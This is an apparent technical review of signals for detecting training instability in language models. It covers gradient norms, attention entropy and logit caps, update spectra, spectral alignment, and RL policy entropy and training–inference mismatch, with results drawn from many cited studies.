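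The analysis covers a single model and could have missed a weak effect at longer range. This kind of analysis could also miss a pattern that involves only rare, extreme norms. In *K2-V2*, gradient spikes and loss spikes were both more common in the first half of training, but that comparison is too coarse to show that either comes first.

### Large gradients just before a spike

Huang and colleagues looked at individual steps in three small training runs. For several loss bumps, the first gradient spikes usually appeared one or two steps before the bump, and in one case seven steps before. This fits the K2 Team's finding that only the last ten steps contain a signal. But the table only covers gradient spikes around loss bumps, so it doesn't show how often gradients spike without one. The observations also come from the first 1,000 steps, when the learning rate was still rising to its peak.

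Spiked gradients seem to cause some of the harm. When the researchers set them to zero, the small model they tested ended up with better predictions. They also simulated what one spike does to the optimiser, using gradients that averaged 0.1 and a single value of 10. The optimiser's moving average of the gradients took about 50 steps to recover, and its average of their squares had not recovered after 200.

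Clipping can make use of a large gradient even if it comes only one step before the loss spike, because the software knows the gradient before it updates the weights. Kumar and colleagues tested this on a model with about a billion weights, trained on 50 billion tokens. At a peak learning rate of 0.001, they counted 12 loss spikes without clipping, 6 with a fixed limit of 1.0, and none with ZClip. The advantage of ZClip's moving limit grew with the learning rate, up to a point:

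| Peak learning rate | Final training loss, fixed limit | Final training loss, ZClip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 0.0005 | 2.27 | 2.24 |
| 0.001 | 2.34 | 2.18 |
| 0.003 | 5.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.005 | 7.28 | 5.91 |

At 0.005, the norm stayed high, both methods clipped continuously, and both runs diverged. A persistently high norm therefore deserves more attention than a single jump.

These results show that limiting large gradients can prevent spikes, but a threshold that works well for clipping can raise too many false alarms when used for monitoring. If the noise in the norm were normally distributed, 0.6% of steps would exceed ZClip's threshold by chance. That is about 74 steps in a run of this length, compared with 6 spikes in the run with a fixed limit. Clipping 74 harmless gradients would have little effect on training, but that many false alarms would soon lead engineers to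 ignore the monitor.

Sources disagree somewhat about slower failures. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, cite earlier work in which the global norm grew uncontrollably before catastrophic loss spikes. They still consider norms a late and ambiguous signal, because normal values differ widely between models and between layers, and a rising norm can also accompany healthy learning. In reinforcement learning, *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that the norm became abnormal only as training collapsed, after the training–inference mismatch had visibly grown. This mismatch is the gap between the probabilities that the training software and the text-generating software assign to the same tokens.

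### Ranking runs and checkpoints

The gradient norm can be more useful for comparing runs than for predicting when a spike will occur. In *When Top-1 Fails*, Verma and Yadav (2026) studied short fine-tuning runs of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. The runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They tested whether each run's highest gradient norm, measured before clipping, identified the runs whose final loss was in the worst tenth.

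The threshold was set on 536 runs and tested on another 135, of which 18 were bad. Of the runs it flagged, 68% were bad, and it caught 94% of the bad runs. These percentages correspond to 17 of the 18 bad runs caught and 8 false alarms among the 117 others. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore (17/18) / (8/117), or about 14. The ratio for no alarm is about 0.06, which is strong evidence that a run was not one of the bad ones.

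The gradient norm was also informative early in training. When Verma and Yadav repeated the test on many random splits of the data, using only the first 25 steps of each 200-step run, 73% to 75% of the flagged runs were bad. When they used the loss instead, the share was slightly higher at step 11 (79%) but lower between steps 50 and 100 (50% to 65%).

The likelihood ratio of 14 applies to a narrow case, in which "bad" meant a relatively high final loss and none of the runs collapsed. The 95% confidence interval for the share of alarms that were correct ran from 50% to 95%. In the largest group of runs, the typical bad run had a maximum gradient norm 362 times that of a stable one. In two other groups the factors were 3.2 and 1.5, so the result may depend heavily on the largest group. Thresholds didn't carry over between model families, and in ordinary next-token models the difference between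 bad and stable runs was smaller and inconsistent.

A related measurement can compare checkpoints without a training log. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, pass one batch of labelled images through a trained classifier and compute the gradient for its last layer only, the "head" that turns features into class scores:

‖g_head‖ = ‖ (1/B) (P − Y) Zᵀ ‖

For a batch of B images, P contains the predicted probabilities, Y has a 1 for each correct class and 0s elsewhere, and Z contains the features that the rest of the network computed. The gradient norm is small when the model gives the correct classes probabilities close to 1.

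Across 25 image classifiers, the correlation between this norm and accuracy was about −0.85, so models with smaller norms tended to be more accurate. Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest norm also came close to choosing the most accurate one. Among 12 models that outline objects in images, ranking them from smallest to largest norm gave almost the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest benchmark score, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between norm and score.

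Wu and Summa call these results illustrative and leave rigorous tests to a later paper. They present the method as a way to choose a checkpoint without validation data, but it needs correct labels, and the images in the object-outlining test came from the validation set. The factor P − Y is the model's prediction error, and the norm correlated with the loss at 0.88, so the norm may measure little more than the loss. If the batch came from the training data, a model that had memorised those images would also have a small norm.

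## Attention entropy, activation statistics and the spectra of weights and updates

The loss and the global gradient norm reveal little about which part of a network has gone wrong. Measurements of its attention heads, activations and weight matrices are more specific and can reveal some faults earlier, but they take more computation and are harder to interpret.

### Attention entropy

For each token i, an attention head computes a logit for every token it can draw on, usually the token itself and all earlier ones. The logit for token j is qᵢ·kⱼ/√d. Here qᵢ (the query) and kⱼ (the key) are vectors of d numbers that the head computes from the two tokens. A softmax turns the logits into weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The attention entropy is

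Ent(Aᵢ) = −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ

An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or 2.08 nats. If it puts 0.93 of its weight on one token and 0.01 on each of the other seven, the entropy is 0.39 nats. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of tokens the head attends to, which is 8 in the first case and about 1.5 in the second.

Monitoring software often averages attention entropy over positions and heads, which can hide a failing head. *Kimi K2* has 61 layers with 64 heads each, so if one head's entropy fell from 2 nats to zero, the mean over all 3,904 heads would fall by only 0.0005 nats. The average also depends on text length. The first token can attend only to itself, so its entropy is always zero, while the ten-thousandth token's entropy could reach 9.2 nats. Switching to longer documents can therefore raise the average even if the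 weights don't change.

Growing logits concentrate attention because softmax depends on the differences between them. Suppose one of eight logits is 1 higher than the other seven. Its token gets 28% of the attention weight, and the entropy is 1.99 nats. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the gap to 10, which gives the token 99.97% of the attention weight and lowers the entropy to 0.0035 nats. Logits can grow quickly in training because each is the product of a query and a key, so doubling both the query and key weights quadruples the logits.

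Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues at Apple made attention entropy a standard signal of instability with *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023). They tracked it in models for images, speech and text, and found that very low entropy accompanied an oscillating or diverging loss. They also proved a lower bound on the entropy that depends on the spectral norm of the query and key weights. A matrix's spectral norm is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. If σ is the spectral norm of the combined query and key weights multiplied by a measure of the size of the inputs, the lowest possible entropy over T tokens is roughly Tσe^(−σ). For 1,024 tokens, the exact bound is about 0.49 nats at σ = 10 and 0.00004 at σ = 20, so doubling σ makes an almost total collapse possible, though not inevitable.

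To test whether concentrated attention causes instability, Zhai and colleagues suddenly multiplied all the attention logits of an image classifier by 10 during training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, attention entropy in the first layer dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. The curvature of the loss had passed the level above which updates overshoot. At epoch 50, the same change caused a smaller drop in entropy, and the model recovered but was less accurate in the end than one trained without the change.

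This is good evidence that sudden logit growth can destabilise training. It is weaker evidence that entropy gives advance warning, because in the runs without intervention, entropy fell at the same time as the loss began to oscillate.

High entropy can also be unhealthy. In a different failure, called rank collapse, attention gives all tokens nearly the same representation, and the gradients of the queries and keys vanish.

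### Maximum logits and how developers limit them

Many developers monitor the attention logits directly, usually by tracking each head's maximum logit, the largest value of qᵢ·kⱼ/√d in the batch. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reports that this maximum grew and the loss diverged at high learning rates in models of two sizes, one about a thousand times larger than the other.

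The fix in that study was QK normalisation, which rescales each query and key before multiplying them. In the simplest version, every query and key gets length √d, so no logit can exceed √d, which is 8 in a head with d = 64. With QK normalisation, a model of 1.2 billion weights trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. But it made training 34% slower in the setup of *YuLan-Mini* (2024), and the developers left it out.

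Soft-capping instead replaces each logit z with c·tanh(z/c). With c = 50, a logit of 20 becomes 19 and a logit of 1,000 becomes 50. *Kimi K2* considers this insufficient because the products of queries and keys can keep growing before the cap applies. It also rules out ordinary QK normalisation, because the model's attention stores keys in compressed form and never fully reconstructs them when generating text.

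Kimi K2's training instead used QK-Clip, the weight-shrinking rule described earlier. If a head's maximum logit S exceeds a threshold τ, the optimiser computes γ = τ/S after the update and, in a standard head, multiplies the query and key weights by √γ each. With τ = 100 and S = 400, it halves both sets of weights, which returns the logit to 100. In Kimi K2 the maximum rose quickly to 100 and settled to lower values only after about 30% of training. Until then, the recorded maximum mostly reflects the cap. One could tell whether the logits were still tending to rise from a log of how many heads the optimiser clipped and by how much.

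Other teams have since adapted both methods. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that in early experiments, repeated clipping shrank key weights shared by several heads almost to zero. Its developers then shifted more of the shrinking to the query weights. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) makes normalisation work with compressed keys. In its comparison with QK-Clip, the maximum logit stayed lower and there were fewer large gradient spikes.

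No single threshold for attention logits separates sound models from faulty ones. *DriveZero* (2026) applies QK-Clip to a driving model with a threshold of 1,000 instead of 100. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured every head of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used model, on 24 prompts. The largest logit was about 4,800, and 26 to 28 heads exceeded 100. These heads were "attention sinks", which put most of their weight on a fixed token, often the first. An alarm set at 100 would go off constantly on this model, so a change from the model's own earlier values is more informative than the level.

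Limiting the attention logits also makes them weaker evidence of a model's health. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) describes training small GPT-2 models with some of their gradients rounded to four bits. In one set of tests, all four unprotected runs collapsed, while none of the four runs with QK normalisation did, even though the rounding fault was still active. An alarm that goes off when a logit exceeds 30 can never go off in a head whose logits cannot exceed 8, so the absence of an alarm there is not evidence that the software computes correctly.

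### Activation entropy and effective rank

Activations are the values that a layer passes on. For a batch, they form a matrix with one row per token and one column per feature. Its singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … measure how far the rows extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Activation entropy treats their squares as shares of a total:

pᵢ = sᵢ² / Σ sⱼ²

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

effective rank = exp(H)

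Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, because nearly all the activity lies in one direction. Some authors don't square the singular values, which gives 2.2 in the second example. A related measure, the stable rank, divides the sum of the squares by the largest square and gives 1.03 for the same values. A log therefore has to include the formula.

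A fall in effective rank means that the activations vary in fewer directions. In the extreme case, every row points the same way and later layers can hardly tell the tokens apart, as in rank collapse. But several harmless changes have the same effect:

- A batch with repetitive text contains less variety to represent. A batch of 50 tokens can't have an effective rank above 50, however good the model is.
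- If all tokens share a large constant component, it dominates the first singular value even when the differences between tokens are intact. Subtracting the mean activation first removes this effect.
- A model may need fewer directions as it specialises. A classifier with ten classes can separate them with about ten directions in its last layer.

So a fall is informative mainly when the software measures the same layer on the same batch each time, and when a comparable healthy run doesn't show it.

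### Spectra of updates

The same formulas apply to weights and to their changes. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them to look for an arithmetic fault before it affected the loss. They trained a model that uses 1 billion of its 8 billion weights for each token, and damaged the backward pass of its attention layers.

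The researchers did the damage by deleting bits from the numbers in two arrays, the output of the attention layer and its gradient. A 16-bit bfloat16 number consists of a sign, a power of two and a 7-bit fraction, and they cut the fraction to two, one or zero bits. With zero bits, every number rounds towards zero to the nearest power of two, so 3.9 becomes 2.

Rounding errors that point in random directions partly cancel. Over 10,000 samples, they add up to about 100 times the size of a single error, whereas errors that all point the same way add up to 10,000 times that size. The theory therefore predicts that a biased fault will gradually concentrate the weight updates in a few directions.

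The whole weight matrix shows this poorly because it also contains the starting weights and everything learned earlier. The researchers instead took the difference between the current weights and those of 500 steps before, ΔW = Wₜ − Wₜ₋₅₀₀, and computed its spectrum. At step 15,000 of the run with zero fraction bits, the results as a percentage of the undamaged run were:

| Measure | Weights | Updates over 500 steps |
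|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 96% | 51% |
| Effective rank | 97% | 87% |

The updates were 104% of their normal size, so monitoring size alone would have missed the fault. The loss and the gradient norm were still falling at this point, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, was still improving. The loss began to rise only around step 19,000, about 4,000 steps later.

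Milder faults were easier to detect from how the updates changed the attention logits. The logits depend on the query and key weights only through the product F = W_q W_kᵀ, so the spectrum of the change in F can show a pattern that is faint in the separate matrices. At step 35,000 of the one-bit run, about 1,000 steps before the loss rose, a close approximation to this change had an effective rank 25.8% lower than in the sound run. The gap for the ordinary updates was 16.6%. With two bits, the gaps were 9.9% for the approximate change in F and 3.5% for the ordinary updates.

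The researchers also tested whether the signal identified the faulty part. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a small component called a router chooses 6 of 128 subnetworks for each token. At step 15,000 of the zero-bit run, the attention spectrum was already about 13% lower, but the entropy of the router's probabilities had changed by less than 0.6%. Changing the training pressure that balances work among the subnetworks instead moved the router entropy much more than the attention spectrum.

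Router entropy has no universal healthy level. Averaged over layers, it was about 94% of its maximum in GPT-OSS-120B and about 49% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both released models. Huang, Wang and colleagues leave open whether the low value is a stable feature of DeepSeek's design or a side effect of training.

The lead of 4,000 steps is promising but comes from a favourable comparison. The researchers could compare the damaged run with a sound run that used the same settings, which a developer training one large model would not have. They also set no alarm threshold in advance and did not measure how much sound runs differ from one another. A likelihood ratio would require that measurement, because healthy updates can be concentrated too.

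### Spectral alignment

A method that needs no sound twin would be more useful in practice. Qiu and colleagues propose one in *Spectral Alignment*. For a weight matrix, let u₁ be the input direction that the matrix amplifies most. The spectral alignment of an input h is the cosine of the angle between the two:

SA = (h·u₁) / (‖h‖ ‖u₁‖)

They argue that in a healthy layer, some inputs in a batch have positive values and others have negative ones. If nearly all have the same sign, the layer pushes different inputs in the same direction. Their theory, worked out for a simple network without attention, predicts that the spectral norm of the weights then grows, followed by the activations and gradients.

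They tested the idea on two failed runs. One was a 12-layer GPT-2 model with low-precision attention, whose loss exploded around step 11,000. In a second-layer key projection matrix, the mean alignment had dropped below −0.2 by step 6,671, while it stayed near zero in a stable run. The spectral norm of the weights looked abnormal only from about step 8,000. The drop in alignment therefore appeared about 1,300 steps before the abnormal spectral norm and 4,300 steps before the explosion.

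The other was a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, trained at five times the learning rate of its stable counterpart. Its mean alignment fell to about −0.2 by step 76, and the loss exploded around step 647.

Simpler measures behaved inconsistently across the two cases. A spectral norm of 7.5 was normal in the GPT-2 setup, but the Qwen run failed after its norm reached only about 2.5. The spectral norm of the gradient fell from 0.08 to 0.01 in the failing GPT-2 run, which looks like an improvement. The stable rank of the Qwen weights stayed near 400 and dropped only just before the failure. The largest activation distinguished the failing GPT-2 run from the stable one early, but gave almost no warning in the Qwen runs.

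The evidence for spectral alignment is weakened because the researchers first identified the troubled layers by their abnormal spectral norms and then examined alignment there. Monitoring a live run would mean tracking many matrices without knowing in advance which one will fail, and some may show one-sided alignment even in healthy runs. A large component shared by all inputs could cause this, just as it lowers the effective rank. With two failing runs and two stable ones, the false-alarm rate is unknown.

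The sign of the mean is arbitrary, because u₁ and −u₁ are equally valid results of the same calculation. An alarm should use the share of inputs on the larger side, since a mean of +0.2 is as one-sided as a mean of −0.2.

### The cost of looking inside

For a text of 4,096 tokens, each head has a table of about 16.8 million logits. FlashAttention, which most large training runs now use, is fast because it computes attention in small blocks and avoids storing this table, but this leaves no stored logits for a monitor to read. Huang, Wang and colleagues argue that changing the attention code or recomputing the logits is unacceptable in a large run.

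Kimi K2's developers nevertheless took each head's maximum logit from the forward pass, and Motif 3's developers combined the maxima from all their processors before each correction. The obstacle therefore seems to be engineering effort more than an absolute limit. FlashAttention also saves the logarithm of each softmax denominator for the backward pass. For a row of 4,096 logits, this value lies between the largest logit and 8.3 (log 4,096) above it. Monitoring it would take little extra compute and would reveal logits in the hundreds, though it is not enough to compute the entropy.

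Another option is to run a small fixed batch through separate, slower code. Xie and colleagues did this with four sequences every 50 to 200 steps. Using a fixed batch also rules out changes in the data as the cause of changes in the measurements, but it can miss an attention head that fails only on text the batch doesn't contain.

Computing spectra doesn't require access to the attention code, but fully decomposing a large matrix is slow. Spectral alignment needs only the top direction, which a few repeated multiplications can approximate. For the query–key product, Huang, Wang and colleagues reduce the calculation to a much smaller matrix with the same nonzero singular values. This cut the time on one processor from 3.6 seconds to 0.12 at size 4,000, but was slower than the full calculation at size 100. Measuring updates also requires keeping an older copy of the weights.

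### Do injected faults resemble natural ones?

Nearly all this evidence comes from failures that researchers provoked. Huang, Wang and colleagues describe their fault as a controlled stress test. Deleting every fraction bit can change a number by up to 50%, while cutting it to bfloat16's usual 7 bits changes it by less than 1%. A weaker natural fault might act more slowly or never matter. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, smaller doses of an attention error delayed the collapse, from 2,800 steps at one reduced dose to 10,100 at the lowest.

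Xie and colleagues also investigated the cause of an apparently natural failure. Haiquan Qiu and Quanming Yao had reported in an earlier paper that GPT-2 collapsed when trained with low-precision FlashAttention. Xie and colleagues reproduced the collapse with a rewritten version of Qiu and Yao's attention code, and all six runs failed within 1,400 steps. The rewritten version kept its running totals in 16 bits, while the standard code uses 32. Switching to 32 bits prevented the collapse, and one such run was still healthy after more than 103,000 steps.

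Two runs with standard FlashAttention-2 also stayed healthy, but they ended at step 4,900 and might have failed later, as happened around step 11,000 in the Spectral Alignment experiments. Still, the result suggests that at least some of the evidence on low-precision attention concerns a fault that production code doesn't have.

The mechanism may be more general than that fault. When Xie and colleagues rounded gradients in other parts of the model, the query weights still grew out of control. The outcome depended on whether the errors kept the same sign from step to step. An unaltered attention error caused a collapse in all five runs, but randomly changing the signs of its elements prevented collapse in all four runs, even though the errors were just as large. Monitors built for biased rounding may therefore detect other biased faults and miss random ones.

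High learning rates are a more natural way to provoke failure than damaged arithmetic, and *Small-scale proxies* found that they make small models show an instability first seen in large ones. This makes the Qwen test more relevant to ordinary training, but the test covers only one kind of failure.

The work by Xie and colleagues also shows how hard it is to turn these signals into alarms. The spectral norms of the query weights overlapped between healthy runs and runs that later collapsed, so they chose a statistic based on the logits instead. For each layer, they averaged the largest logit of every query, and they raised an alarm when the highest layer average exceeded 30. In six pairs of faulty runs, one run in each pair switched on QK normalisation at the alarm and did not collapse. The untreated run always collapsed after its partner's alarm. But the statistic also exceeded 30 in a model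 they trained with no injected fault and no protection, and that model never collapsed.

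## Output entropy and training–inference mismatch

Output entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, computed with the same formula as attention entropy. It matters most in reinforcement learning (RL), where the loss is hard to interpret. RL also uses one program to generate the model's responses and another to compute the updates, which adds a source of error that pretraining does not have.

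### Computing output entropy

At one position in a text, the output entropy is

H = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

where the sum runs over every token k in the vocabulary. If four tokens share the probability equally, H is log 4, or 1.39 nats. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.17 nats.

The entropy formula doesn't involve the correct answer. A model that gives a probability of 0.97 to a wrong token and 0.01 to the right one has an entropy of 0.17 nats and a loss of 4.6. Low entropy means the model is certain, and only another measurement can show whether it is right.

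RL researchers call the model a policy, so the number in their logs is the policy entropy, the average of H over the responses that the model writes. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that an estimate from the training problems also holds well for unseen ones. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer.)

Its formula pools the tokens of all responses. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead averages within each response, then across responses. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.5 and another has 900 tokens with a mean of 0.1. Pooling gives 0.14, and averaging by response gives 0.30. A change in response length can therefore change the logged entropy, and by different amounts under the two rules.

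### Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

In GRPO, a common RL method, the model writes several responses to each problem and a program scores them. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0, the correct ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct responses more probable and the tokens of the others less probable.

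Entropy can go either way, depending on which tokens gain. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.50 nats. If the likelier one earns a reward and rises to 0.85, the entropy falls to 0.42. If the other one does and rises to 0.25, the entropy rises to 0.56. Cui and colleagues derive the general rule:

change in H ≈ −η · Cov( log p(a), p(a) · A(a) )

Here a is a possible choice, A(a) is its advantage, η is the learning rate, and the covariance is over the choices the model makes. Entropy falls when more likely choices tend to have higher advantages.

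This is usual because a pretrained model already tends to favour good answers. In the 7-billion-weight model the researchers tracked, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each choice separately, which isn't true of a neural network, but the measured changes in entropy followed the covariance closely.

As entropy falls, it also gets harder to raise again, because a method can't earn a reward if the model never tries it. If the model uses an unusual method in 1% of its responses, about 8% of groups of eight responses will include it at least once. If it uses the method in 0.1% of responses, under 1% of groups will.

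Entropy can fall without any learning. GRPO and related methods stop raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set fraction, often 20%, since the model wrote the responses, and they also limit decreases. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes runs with random rewards, from which a model can learn nothing useful. In these runs, the limit on increases still lowered entropy, and the limit on decreases raised it. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), entropy also depends on the variety of the training data and the reuse of responses from an earlier version of the model. A log of policy entropy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing these details.

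### The relation between reward and entropy

In the runs by Cui and colleagues, the validation score rose as entropy fell, and a simple curve described the relation:

R = −a · e^H + b

R is the score, H is the policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and type of task. The constant a sets how much the score rises for a given fall in entropy. When the entropy reaches zero, R equals b − a, the highest score on the curve.

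With made-up values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the score is 35% at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 57% at 0.1 nats. Reducing entropy from 0.1 nats to zero would add only 3 percentage points, bringing the score to its maximum of 60%.

The researchers fitted the curve to 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math), using mathematics and programming tasks. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Three RL algorithms gave the same curve on one model, which suggests that the curve's constants depend on the model and the data more than on the algorithm.

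Two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often fit a smooth curve, so a good fit alone proves little. Predicting later scores is a stronger test. Using only the first 36 steps of training on the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers predicted the scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. But the curve only converts entropy into a score, so predicting the score at a particular step also requires the entropy at that step.

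The relation held for runs without measures to keep entropy up, and Cui and colleagues don't claim that it is universal. They note that other teams saw different patterns with other models or with data from other sources. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the evidence on cause also conflicts, because some researchers improved performance by preventing a fall in entropy and others by minimising it.

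*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares RL methods, and its results weaken the case for using entropy as a general measure of progress. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 3-billion-weight model solved 61% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, and its 7-billion-weight model solved 71%. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues proposed for preserving entropy, each had the best average over five benchmarks at one of the two model sizes, but across all the methods, higher entropy did not reliably mean better scores.

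For monitoring, the most important feature of the curve is that lower entropy goes with a higher score within a run. Entropy ended near zero in all of Cui and colleagues' main runs, so an alarm for near-zero entropy would have gone off in every one of them, including those that had learned as much as their data allowed. A health certificate that required a fixed minimum entropy would have the same problem.

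### Telling mastery from collapse

Low entropy alone doesn't show whether a model has found reliable methods or has stopped trying alternatives too soon. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

The first check is accuracy on problems kept out of training. If accuracy is still rising as entropy falls, the model is probably learning. If it has levelled off, a useful second check is pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts.

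Suppose one model always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem in 60% of its attempts. Both have an average accuracy of 60%. With 64 attempts per problem, the first still solves 60 and the second almost certainly solves all 100. Only the second can learn more from these problems with GRPO, because the first model's responses to any one problem all earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero.

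Accuracy and pass@64 can rank real models differently. Among the models with 7 billion weights in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one trained with DAPO had the highest accuracy on MATH500 (77.2%) when each model always chose the most likely token. Its pass@64 was 92.6%, below the 94.8% and 94.0% of two models with lower accuracy.

A collapse in accuracy needs to be checked against response length and answer format. The larger Clip-Cov model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Over the same period, its responses grew to the maximum length and the share with an answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect answers that were cut off or unreadable, not lost mathematical ability. Recovery was difficult in either case because nearly every response failed, so the advantages provided little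 learning signal for the updates.

*Revisiting Entropy* also reports that models with more severe entropy collapse are worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy less closely. Measuring calibration on held-out problems is therefore another way to detect overconfidence.

High entropy can be a failure too. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes "entropy explosion", in which the model's choices become so random that noise dominates the gradient. A monitor that alerts only on low entropy would miss it.

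The entropy of the smallest *K2-Horizon* model, with 0.9 billion weights, collapsed when the K2 Team applied its mathematics RL to a checkpoint from late in mid-training. The team then alternated between mathematics and programming, with two rounds of each. This fits the finding that varied data affects entropy, since a second kind of task rewards different tokens.

The order of training may have helped for other reasons. On its 3.7B and 7B models, the team found that programming RL worked better from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics than from the mid-trained model. It also reports that small models tend to fall into repetitive loops after long training on extended tasks. Repetition probably lowers the average entropy too, because the next token in a loop is easy to predict. Reading some responses is therefore a useful check when interpreting the average.

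### How training–inference mismatch arises

In most large RL systems, an inference engine such as vLLM generates the responses because it is built for speed. A separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron then computes the gradients. Both engines use the same weights, so any given token should have the same probability in both, but in practice the two probabilities differ slightly.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the difference to two sources. The training and inference engines use different kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. Even the same kernel may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which changes the rounding errors. Lower numerical precision makes these errors larger. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small error can also change which subnetworks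 the router selects, so the two engines may run different parts of the model.

The effect on a token is usually tiny, but not always. In one example with Qwen3-8B, the inference engine ranked "that" as the most likely next token, while the training engine assigned 56% probability to a colon followed by a line break.

To estimate the mismatch, the software saves the log-probability of each token as the inference engine writes it. The training engine then processes the same text with the same weights, and the software subtracts:

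δ = log p_train − log p_inference

The ratio of the two probabilities is ρ = e^δ. If the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.80 and the training engine gives it 0.75, then δ is about −0.065 and ρ about 0.94. With no mismatch, δ is 0 and ρ is 1 for every token.

Averaging δ over millions of tokens lets positive and negative values cancel. Averaging absolute differences prevents this but can still hide a few extreme tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that collapse often started with one or a few tokens in a response. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and about 0.01 in the training engine, while the other tokens' probabilities differed by about 0.001. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one such token raises the mean difference only from 0.001 to about 0.0014. *LongCat-Next* instead counts the responses in which at least one token's probability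 differs by more than 0.4.

Small differences can also add up over a long response. If δ is 0.001 at each of 1,000 tokens, the two engines' probabilities for the whole response differ by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Many RL systems correct for the mismatch by multiplying each token's contribution to the update by its ratio ρ. But as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this corrects only for the mismatch in the next token's probability, not in the probability of the text before it.

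### Does mismatch cause collapse?

The best evidence that training–inference mismatch can make training reward fall comes from the zero-mismatch study. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, once with vLLM and once with VeXact, an inference engine the study built to match the training engine bit for bit. The inference engine was the only intended difference between the runs. With vLLM, the training reward rose to 0.574 by about step 280 and then fell to 0.255. With VeXact, it kept rising, to 0.753.

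The same pattern appeared in smaller models, with other random seeds and in a model from the Llama family, though nearly all the training was on mathematics. A further test suggests that the harm arises because an update that is right for the training engine can be wrong for the engine that generates the text. Over the first 10 steps of one vLLM run, 17.3% of the changes in token log-probabilities had the opposite sign to the advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

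*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that mismatch is a failure of optimisation that develops during training, rather than a fixed numerical flaw. Its main evidence is that lowering the learning rate at the right moment suppressed the mismatch and stabilised training. The two accounts are compatible, since rounding may create the first differences and training may then move the weights to values where the same rounding does more damage.

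How much harm the mismatch does also depends on how the software handles it. In the VeXact experiments, training with vLLM came close to the zero-mismatch result when it limited the correction for single tokens and discarded responses with a large total mismatch. A level of mismatch that ruins an uncorrected run may therefore be tolerable in a corrected one, so a log should record which corrections were active.

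If the training and inference engines are designed to match exactly, their mismatch should be zero however badly training is going, so a zero is no evidence about stability. A nonzero value would be strong evidence of a software or hardware error.

### Mismatch as an early warning

The main evidence that mismatch gives early warning comes from *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*, published in February 2026. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems, with 16 responses to each of 128 problems per step. They measured mismatch as the standard deviation of ρ over all tokens in a step.

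Researchers took a setup in which mismatch didn't grow abnormally and deliberately gave tokens with a probability below 0.1 1.2, 2 or 3 times their usual weight in the updates. Mismatch then grew, faster with the stronger distortions, and the model's performance declined irreversibly. Giving low-probability tokens no weight had a similar effect. But random changes to the token weights that didn't favour any kind of token caused no abnormal growth. The results resemble those for rounding errors in attention, where randomising the signs of the errors prevented collapse.

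Early in the distorted runs, mismatch had already grown noticeably while entropy and the gradient norm still looked normal. This order matters because going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data did not prevent collapse, so little of a run may be recoverable if the warning comes late.

There is still little evidence that a rise in mismatch gives early warning. The clearest example comes from runs that the researchers had sabotaged, and they judged the order of events from plots. They set no alarm threshold and reported neither a lead time in steps nor a false-alarm rate, so the likelihood ratio of such a rise is unknown.

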